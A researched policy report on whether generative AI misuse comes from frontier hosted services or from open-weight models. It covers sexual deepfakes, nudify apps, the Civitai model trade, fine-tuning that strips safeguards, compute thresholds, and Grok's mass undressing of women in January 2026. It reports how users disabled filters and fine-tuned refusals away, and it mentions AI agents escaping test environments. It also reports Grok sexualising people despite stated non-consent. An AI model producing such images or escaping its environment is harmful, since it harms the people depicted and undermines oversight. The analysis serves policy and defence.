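# The Sources of Generative AI Misuse: Frontier Services and Open Models

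## What it means to trace a harm to a frontier service or an open model

Generative AI models are computer programs trained on very large collections of existing material to produce new text, images, sound, video or code on request. Since 2022 they have become good enough and easy enough to use that someone who cannot draw can make a photorealistic picture from one typed sentence. Most people use them for ordinary things, but some have used them to make sexual images of others without consent, to produce child sexual abuse material, to imitate a relative's voice on the phone and ask for money, or to break into computer networks.

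There are two simple answers to the question of which systems people who misuse generative AI rely on. One is that harm comes mainly from the first models to reach a new capability, which a few rich companies build before anyone has much experience of guarding them. The other is that harm comes mainly later, once cheaper, open or less guarded models have the same capability and anyone who wants one can get it. The first model to reach a capability is its first frontier instance, and the later spread of that capability to other models is proliferation.

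If most harm starts when a dangerous capability first appears in a frontier system, a handful of companies could prevent it and a government could monitor them, whereas careful behaviour by those companies would do little more than delay harm that mostly occurs after the capability spreads. California's legislators included both views in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The bill's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. In the opening findings, legislators wrote that the state should track serious risks from the most advanced systems and avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that those smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

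Misuse here means deliberate misuse by people, such as a criminal directing an AI agent to break into a company's network. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also done damage that nobody asked for. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release, the Governor of California's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those are failures of control, which have different causes and remedies from misuse.

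### Hosted services and open weights

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and some code to run them, so whoever controls that file controls the model.

With a hosted service, the company keeps the model on its own servers. The user sends a request and gets back only the output, so the company can refuse the request, inspect the output, keep a log and close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model and anyone can download it, run it in private and alter it. The developer cannot recall it, and the think tank CFG writes in *Beyond the binary* that such models "cannot be contained" once released.

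The two categories overlap more than the usual "open versus closed" argument suggests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether a component is available at all, from access, whether a given person can use it in practice. The paper's hardware figures show how much access can vary among released models. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, even with the model compressed to a lower numerical precision, while a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model runs on a personal computer. Somebody without the hardware can rent it or pay a website that runs an open model for its customers.

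That website is technically a hosted service, but its owner, not the model's developer, decides what to filter, and may have gone into business specifically to offer unfiltered output. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe a supply chain of this kind behind sexual deepfakes. Developers publish weights, which platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute. Other people modify the models and upload the new versions, and app makers build products on them for customers who may never learn which model they are using.

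### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and there are four main kinds. A developer can remove harmful material from the training data. It can train the model to decline certain requests. It can add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. It can also monitor accounts and suspend the people who abuse them.

OpenAI used most of these on DALL-E 2, the image generator it launched as a hosted service in April 2022. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the generated pictures, required users to register and suspended suspicious ones. Developers combine safeguards because each one lets some misuse through. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by computer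 scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

Download the weights and the stack comes apart, though not all at once:

- Account monitoring goes immediately, because there is no account. Solaiman and colleagues note that outsiders can monitor locally run models poorly or not at all.
- Filters on requests and outputs go almost as fast. They sit outside the weights, and whoever has the code can switch them off. Stability AI shipped its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter for explicit pictures, which Kamachee and colleagues say users could disable trivially. The company's terms of use did not help either, since nobody can enforce terms on a stranger's computer.
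- Trained refusals do travel with the file, because training has altered the weights themselves. So does "unlearning", a related technique in which a developer suppresses an ability that an image or video model has already acquired. A user can wear both away with further training. Kamachee and colleagues call most current unlearning methods brittle, although they cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of such training and left the model able to learn from harmless pictures.
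- Filtered training data lasts best. If a model has never seen a kind of material, it has no ready ability to produce it, and a user has to teach it from scratch. Enough teaching will do it in the end. The gain is in the work, data and skill that it costs.

A hosted model can still be unsafe. Hosting gives a company the means to prevent misuse, but the company may not use them, as the mass misuse of xAI's Grok at the turn of 2026 showed.

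### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The "further training" in that list is fine-tuning. Training a model from scratch takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, so the model keeps its general abilities but uses them differently. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on its own reports. The same procedure can remove a model's refusals or teach an image model a subject its developer tried to exclude.

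Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this even cheaper. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves the tables unchanged and learns a correction to each one, stored as two narrow strips that multiply to give a full-sized table. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a "rank 8" correction needs two strips of 4,096 by 8. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full table. The result is a small add-on file that people can trade and load on top of the original model.

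People trade many add-ons for open models. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRA add-ons on its site in 2024, for all kinds of purposes. Kamachee and colleagues argue that fine-tuned versions of open models, more than the originals, are a major contributor to misuse. If they are right, safety tests that only send requests to the original model may miss much of what people will get out of it a month later.

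### Two senses of "frontier"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions of "frontier", along with the complaint that the word is hype, and concludes that there is no agreed definition. Two of the definitions matter for tracing misuse.

One definition of "frontier" is relative and covers the models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies adopted a version of this definition at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The same idea works within a single medium, since at any given time some image generator or voice cloner is the best of its kind.

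The other definition sets a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A lawmaker can classify every model above that threshold as a frontier model.

A model can meet one definition of "frontier" without meeting the other. An image generator can lead the world at photorealistic faces after using a small fraction of the training compute of a large language model. A language model that passed the compute threshold two years ago still meets that definition, even if newer models are far more capable. California's law also requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program that only clones voices would probably fail that test, however much compute was used to train it. Calling something a frontier image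 or voice model therefore ranks it against others of its kind at a certain date and implies nothing about its training compute.

### Why regulators count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, gives the practical case for using one. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results are available only once the model exists, and evidence of harm only once people use it. The report also calls thresholds imperfect proxies and advises lawmakers to choose a measure that fits their purpose. To prevent misuse of particular dangerous capabilities, it suggests that results on tests of those capabilities may fit better.

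A compute threshold puts duties on the right companies only if the dangerous models are also the largest, so regulators have a stake in where misuse comes from. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The 2026 amendments kept that threshold, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*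 (2026) describes. A federal reporting rule, also set at 10^26, ended when the government revoked the executive order that contained it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model is above the EU's compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission also generally treats text-to-image and text-to-video models as general-purpose models once their training compute passes 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount that triggers the heavier duties. However, a developer who releases such a model under a genuinely free licence owes little beyond a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

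Under the Commission's interpretation, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning falls below that threshold, and LoRA fine-tuning falls far below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen but objects that they do not govern what happens after training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly argues that existing rules tell developers what to do but barely address who gains access to the capability downstream.

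California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It was not aimed at deepfakes or telephone fraud. A record of these smaller crimes is relevant to the law only if the same pattern would hold for catastrophes, and that requires a separate argument.

### Four questions for each case

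Each of the simple answers conflates how advanced a model is with how tightly somebody controls it, but the two can vary separately. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights only four months after OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, so an open model can be close to the most advanced in its medium when it is released. A hosted service can be cheap, loosely controlled and well behind the leaders. Separating capability from control takes four questions.

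1. Which model did the person use? Apps and criminal chatbots often carry brand names of their own, so a useful answer gets down to the base model, and to any fine-tuned version in between.
2. How close was it to the best model in its medium at the time? The date that counts is the date of the misuse. A leading image generator of 2022 was an old one by 2025.
3. Were its weights open? If the person reached an open model through somebody else's website, the answer is still yes, and it matters who ran the website.
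4. What safeguards did it have? A filter that the user could delete counts for less than one on a company's server, and a rule in a licence counts for less again.

Often only some of these questions can be answered from the record, and the gaps are systematic. A company that hosts a model can search its logs and publish what it finds. Nobody holds logs for a model on a private computer, so its misuse tends to surface only when the output does, or when police seize the machine. This detection bias may make misuse of hosted services look more common, relative to other misuse, than it is. Even a complete answer identifies only the tool used, which does not establish that the tool caused the harm. Skilled people were pasting faces onto other bodies with Photoshop long before 2022. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond the tools people already had, and estimating it requires knowing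 what the offender would have done without the model.

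## Sexual deepfakes of adults: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and the open video models

A deepfake is a synthetic picture or video of an identifiable person that looks real. Many deepfakes are sexual, and the people shown in them, nearly always women, did not consent. This abuse is older than the current image generators, so comparing them with earlier tools gives some idea of what they added.

### Face swaps and DeepNude

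The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when users of a Reddit forum called r/deepfakes began sharing pornographic videos with celebrities' faces laid over the performers'. Reddit banned the forum in 2018, but the software was free and people kept improving it. A face-swap program learns two faces from many pictures of each, then redraws one over the other frame by frame. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) conclude from studies of that period that programs such as DeepFaceLab required substantial technical expertise. Few people had the skill to make the videos, and they mainly targeted famous women.

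DeepNude, a desktop app released in June 2019, took almost no skill to use. The user loaded a photograph of a clothed woman, and the app generated a fake nude image of her. Its anonymous developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies survived. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 complaint by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, that the code-sharing site GitHub had been hosting code for DeepNude and DeepFaceLab. DeepNude may not have been the first such service. An article from the computing association USENIX reports that some websites claim to have been selling AI-generated nudes since 2018.

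DeepNude was easy to use, but its results were crude. It relied on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Kamachee and colleagues describe the GANs of those years as unstable and their images as often easy to tell from photographs. Before 2022, someone could make a realistic fake with a lot of work or a poor one with very little, and neither method involved a leading AI company's service.

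### Two image generators, four months apart

In 2022, a technique called diffusion made it easy to generate realistic images. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided at each step by a written description. In April 2022, DALL-E 2 used this technique to turn a sentence into something close to a photograph, and Stable Diffusion followed in August.

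The two releases come close to a natural experiment, because the models had similar abilities but very different controls. OpenAI hosted and filtered DALL-E 2, while Stable Diffusion was open and had a filter that users could remove. Stable Diffusion's developers also trained it on LAION-5B, a huge, weakly filtered collection of web pictures that included a good deal of pornography. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get some sexual pictures past its filters. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, communities had formed to make such images with it.

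At first people mostly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of celebrities. In September 2022 researchers published DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model one particular person or object from a few photographs. Users also took up inpainting, in which the model redraws one region of an existing picture, and volunteers built graphical interfaces for people who could not program. With these additions to the original model, users could target anybody who had a few photographs online.

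The commercial trade grew quickly. Kamachee and colleagues cite the analytics company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery drew 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that social media links advertising undressing apps had increased by more than 2,400% since the start of the year, and connected the apps' popularity with the release of open diffusion models. The number of advertising links mostly measures how heavily sellers promoted the apps. The visitor figure is better evidence of demand, although a visitor doesn't necessarily make an image.

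### What else differed between them

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also differed in ways other than control. DALL-E 2's users had to verify an email address and state what they wanted the model for, whereas Stable Diffusion was free to anyone with a computer that could run it. Nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune DALL-E 2, while a large community wrote guides, editors and variants for Stable Diffusion. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap in misuse.

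Most of these differences follow from publishing the weights, though. People cannot fine-tune a model they do not have, and they are unlikely to build a free nude editor around a service that can close their account. This comparison does not show how much price, editing tools and community each contributed, but publishing the weights brings all three together.

Stable Diffusion's lead in abuse may partly reflect its wider use. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that open image generators had long since overtaken closed ones in the number of pictures made. Some misuse of DALL-E 2 may also have gone unseen, because only OpenAI had the logs and a picture that a user made and kept would have left no public trace. A large trade in DALL-E 2 nudes would probably have been noticed, though, given how visible the trade in Stable Diffusion nudes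 was.

Training data also differed, including between versions of Stable Diffusion. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, again with open weights, but this time it had filtered adult pictures out of the training data. Users complained that the new version was useless for nudity, and many stayed with the old one, which nobody could withdraw. Stability AI released its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023 without giving details about sexual content in the training data, and sexual use rose again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai, a model-sharing site.

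| Base model | First released | Variants with a sexual tag | Sexual variants per non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 looks like a triumph for data filtering, but I would not put that much weight on it.

The ratios imply about 75,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and about 900 of version 2, so people largely abandoned version 2 for non-sexual uses too. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants fell by more than half between the two versions. Filtering probably drove some users away, since they gave the lack of nudity as a reason for leaving. But version 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes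 may have contributed.

Filtering therefore seems to have worked partly by making the model unpopular. That is a problem for a company that wants users, and may be why Stability AI appears to have reversed it. A hosted service with weak filters was missing in 2022 but came later with Grok.

### Civitai, Hugging Face and the trade in variants

Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release, as a site for sharing variants of the model and pictures made with them. Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from the site. Users posted about 860 images a day in January 2023 and nearly 179,000 in December 2024. Sexual content grew disproportionately over that time, and a significant number of the models were made to imitate real people. Wagner and Cetinic point out that sharing a model has a greater effect than sharing a picture,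 because everyone who downloads the model can make any number of new pictures.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) set out to count the models of real people, starting with every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and four in five were LoRA add-ons. Some of the targets were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

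The researchers labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is an open image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They judged that 2,083 of the variants were for depicting identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women. The 96% comes from this smaller, hand-labelled sample, not from the 34,439 models behind the study's other well-known figure.

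Hawkins and colleagues counted these tools but, for ethical reasons, made no pictures with them. A model of an actress can also make non-sexual pictures of her. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual pictures, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people and an accurate tag could get a model removed. Some descriptions still made the purpose clear, including one that described the training pictures as sexual. The count also omits models that people trained and kept private. The researchers did not study misuse of hosted services, so their count can't be used to compare its size with that of the open trade.

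Hawkins and colleagues estimate from model descriptions and online tutorials that making one of these models takes about 20 photographs, a good consumer graphics card and 15 minutes. People also moved quickly to better models. Flux had been out for only a few months, but 29% of its variants in the hand-labelled sample were for depicting real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants.

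Distributors can remove models, but users have moved many of them to other sites. Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 image models on eight sharing sites with descriptions that advertised uses the sites prohibit or restrict. The day after Civitai's April change, a large batch moved to an archive site with no published content policy. About 12% of all the models were no longer on their original site but were still available through the archive.

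Most of those models were not for deepfakes. Wang and colleagues classed 935 of them as tools for depicting real people, and many of the others broke rules on copyright or on sexual content in general. The study's figures are better evidence of how long a banned model stays available than of how much abuse there is.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removing a model is still worthwhile after its release. A determined person will find the archive, but many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little skill, and small obstacles may stop them. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with online piracy, where one researcher concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The analogy is reasonable, though people who pirate films could buy a legal copy instead, and there is no legal substitute for a nude picture of a classmate.

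### What runs inside a nudify app

People can get such a picture without handling a model file by uploading a photograph to a "nudify" app or website, which returns an undressed version for a small fee. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular, easy-to-find sites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Most explicitly offered to undress women, not people in general. Some only removed clothing, while others showed the person in sexual positions. Customers could pay by credit card or cryptocurrency, and Cui and colleagues cite the study for prices as low as six cents a picture.

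The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

Much less is known about which models the apps use. A visitor can see a site's prices and features but not its model, and the owner has no reason to disclose it. Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps* reports that the underlying models seem to have been trained mainly on images of women, and little more can be inferred from outside. Kamachee and colleagues credit the apps to open models and the free tools around them. That explanation fits the timing and the economics, since an open model has no developer who can cut off a customer. Wang and colleagues add some direct evidence.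 They found two companies selling online access to 3,930 of the prohibited or restricted models they had identified, so a business could build on those models without running them itself. None of this identifies the model behind a particular app, and some apps may send their customers' photographs to a mainstream hosted service.

Hugging Face hosts demonstration pages, called Spaces, where anyone can run a model from a web browser. Their source code is open to inspection, which offers a rare view of how they work. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European watchdog AI Forensics, examined these pages in three ways.

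They first collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on outputs, and none showed a check on inputs. Next they took the models behind the top image-editing Spaces and asked each, in plain words and without trickery, to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven of nine complied. Finally they put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week these received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture.

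Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their tools as sexual. But the figure may describe the users of unfamiliar free tools more than users of image editors generally, since people who want to remove a background can use well-known editors, while people whose requests those editors have blocked go looking for obscure ones. A language model did most of the sorting, with human checks on a subset, and the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

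The test of the nine models has fewer complications, and it helps show who could prevent the abuse. The models are open, but Hugging Face runs these demonstrations on its own infrastructure, so it could check their output much as OpenAI checked DALL-E 2's. In August 2026 AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images.

### Wan and the move to video

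Video followed the same course about three years later. By 2025 the leading closed generators included OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Runway's Gen-4. To see which open models people were using for sexual video, Kamachee and colleagues chose ten open-weight families, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face. They searched for mentions of them on six Reddit forums (three sexual, three not), on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stood out among the ten.

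| What the researchers counted | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of non-sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Search hits on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Model variants on Civitai and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so the first figure is weak evidence that it particularly attracted people making sexual content. Reddit gives better evidence, since Wan's share was two and a half times as high on the sexual forums as on the others. However, Stable Video Diffusion, an older open model from Stability AI, led on the sexual forums with 46%.

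These shares only compare open models with each other, so they cannot show that open models lead overall. When the study added one closed generator, xAI's Grok Imagine, to the Reddit search, that model accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussion. Search hits are also a rough measure of use, because a forum post can mention a model without anyone having made a video, and a short search term like "Wan" can match unrelated things. The study counted all kinds of sexual video because searching specifically for non-consensual material would have raised legal and ethical problems.

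Alibaba reported filtering sexual content from Wan's training data, as Stability AI had done for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Wan still became a favourite for making sexual videos. Alibaba described the filtering in one sentence, without details, and did not answer the researchers' questions. Either the filter was weak or fine-tuning restored what it had removed. None of the ten developers reported testing what their model could do after harmful fine-tuning.

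### Which models made the images

Cui and colleagues analyzed the images themselves, which gives better evidence of what people used than counts of downloads and search hits, since those show only what people could have used. Over 41 days from late January to early March 2026, they collected posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone, often a person they know. They identified 24,105 synthetic items, about a third of them videos, and ran them through a commercial detector that estimates which model produced a picture.

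The detector attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan and 7% to the next most common model, HunyuanVideo, which is also open. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Most people requesting images on the board could not make their own, and 61 regular producers supplied about a fifth of everything posted.

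This is the most direct evidence available on which models people use, but the detector could not attribute 2,363 pictures in which somebody had altered only the clothing in a real photograph. Nudify apps sell this kind of edit, and Grok's users had been asking for it a few weeks earlier. Some posters linked to Grok and Meta AI, and the researchers saw a few cases of people tricking general-purpose services into producing such images. Hosted services could therefore account for more of the abuse than the attributed images suggest, especially since people who get what they want from an app have no need to ask on 4chan.

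Even with that gap, the dates are evidence against both simple accounts of where misuse comes from. DALL-E 2, the first model to make photorealistic images easy, was closed, and there is no sign that it became a tool for this abuse. The abuse also didn't depend on a much later and cheaper imitation, since Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2 and was close to it in quality. In video, Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 in February 2025, about two months after OpenAI opened Sora to the public and a year after it first showed Sora's results.

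Once an open model is good enough, people may keep using it long after better ones appear. SDXL was two and a half years old when Cui and colleagues collected their data, but it was still the most common base for the variants people shared on the board.

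## Grok in January 2026: mass misuse of a leading company's own service

In 2022, DALL-E 2 was both hosted and well filtered, so it is hard to tell whether hosting or filtering kept it out of the deepfake trade. The Grok case helps separate the two effects. Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs as a hosted service. At the time of the misuse, xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account that answers users' posts. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok's image generator was then a model called Aurora.

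### From the edit button to the block

Users were already asking Grok to undress people before the surge. xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to put women in bikinis rose through December, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

On 29 December, X users began using a new feature that let them edit any picture on the network with one click. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. These dates come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by a British non-profit. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times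 the 311,762 made in the previous nine days.

A user typically replied to someone's photograph with an instruction, and Grok posted the altered version publicly in the same conversation. A 23-year-old student had shared a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. A stranger got Grok to remove him and put her in a bikini, and a second stranger asked for something more revealing. She told Bloomberg that she and her friends reported the pictures to X and never got a response (*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, 2026, Bloomberg's story published in full by The Star).

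X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). AI Forensics found that paying users had made 22% of the images before the change. If nobody had upgraded and paying users had kept generating images at the same rate, the limit would have cut output by about 78%. Conger and colleagues do report a large fall, but anyone willing to pay could still use the feature.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* notes that this applied to paying users too. X blocked these edits worldwide, but it blocked Grok from generating such images from scratch only where they are illegal.

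These measures reduced the abuse on X. About half of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. Because the share had already fallen by the time of the announcement, X had probably begun tightening its filters earlier. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Media Leader cited tests by The Verge in which it was still easy to undress women in images.

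The larger gap was outside X. Grok's separate app and website kept generating sexual content in private, and some of it was far more explicit than anything its account had posted. On 20 January AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of people there. Later checks also found failures:

- In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that had found such material still on the platform.
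- In September, Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content.
- Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user stated that they had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounted in October.

Checks like these establish that the abuse was still possible. They don't establish that it continued on January's scale.

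### Four counts of the same flood

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with sexual deepfakes. The first large analysis was AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an hourly count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their analyses on 22 January.

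| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Posts by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
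| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |

The totals of 1.8 million and 3 million are closer than they look, because Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted men, women and children. AI Forensics found that 53% of its images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. Counting only women therefore gives about 43% of all its images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

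The larger estimate has little sampling error. With a random sample of 20,000, the margin on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images out of 3 million. Classification errors matter more. The centre used an AI tool with an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that fit the definition with the share of fitting images that the tool flagged. Wrongly flagged images and missed images partly cancel out in the total, but the F1 score alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

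The relative sampling error is much larger for children, because the estimate rests on 101 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 0.505%. The standard error is the square root of 0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000, about 0.05 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% range of 0.41% to 0.60%. Applying these percentages to 4.6 million images gives a central estimate of about 23,000 and a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

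That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging the pictures. Researchers checked by eye that each person was clearly under 18, so false positives should be few. They may well have missed some children, since the first pass relied on AI and they left out anyone whose age was in doubt. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which goes beyond the evidence. The centre's category includes children in swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. AI Forensics' figure of 2% is not comparable with the centre's estimate, because it covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

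### Bikinis, consent and what happens in private

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear and "similarly revealing clothing", so its total of 3 million includes pictures that are not pornographic and would be unremarkable if the woman had posted them herself. The harm in most of these cases depends on consent, which the centre did not examine. Its researchers had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person or an invented one, or whether the original was already sexual.

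Other evidence fills part of that gap. In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, as one would expect if users were mostly altering strangers' photographs. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. That sample is too small, and its selection too uncertain, to apply the same share to the 3 million images. Stricter counting can also give far lower figures. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that the detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, compared with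 the centre's average of 190 a minute for all sexualised images.

Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 180,000 in nine days, or 20,000 a day. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues monitored a few weeks later produced fewer than 600 synthetic items a day. The 4chan material was more explicit, so this comparison is only of volume, not severity.

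Bloomberg's comparison with other websites is much less reliable. Oh found that "the other top five websites" for such content averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, compared with 6,700 for Grok. Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the total for all five sites, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If 79 is instead the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour, and the ratio falls to about 17. The figures also count different things, since "sexually suggestive" is a broader category than "undressing".

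Oh's count may also have missed many Grok images. She put the sexualised share of Grok's output at 85%, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the newspaper's data average more than 20,000 an hour.

The bigger problem with comparing Grok to nudify sites is that Grok published its results and most of those sites do not. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites web-traffic estimates of more than 38 million visits worldwide to leading nudify sites in October 2026. If one visit in ten produced an image, those sites would make nearly 4 million images a month. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate, but the traffic is high enough that Grok's lead in public images does not prove it made more images overall.

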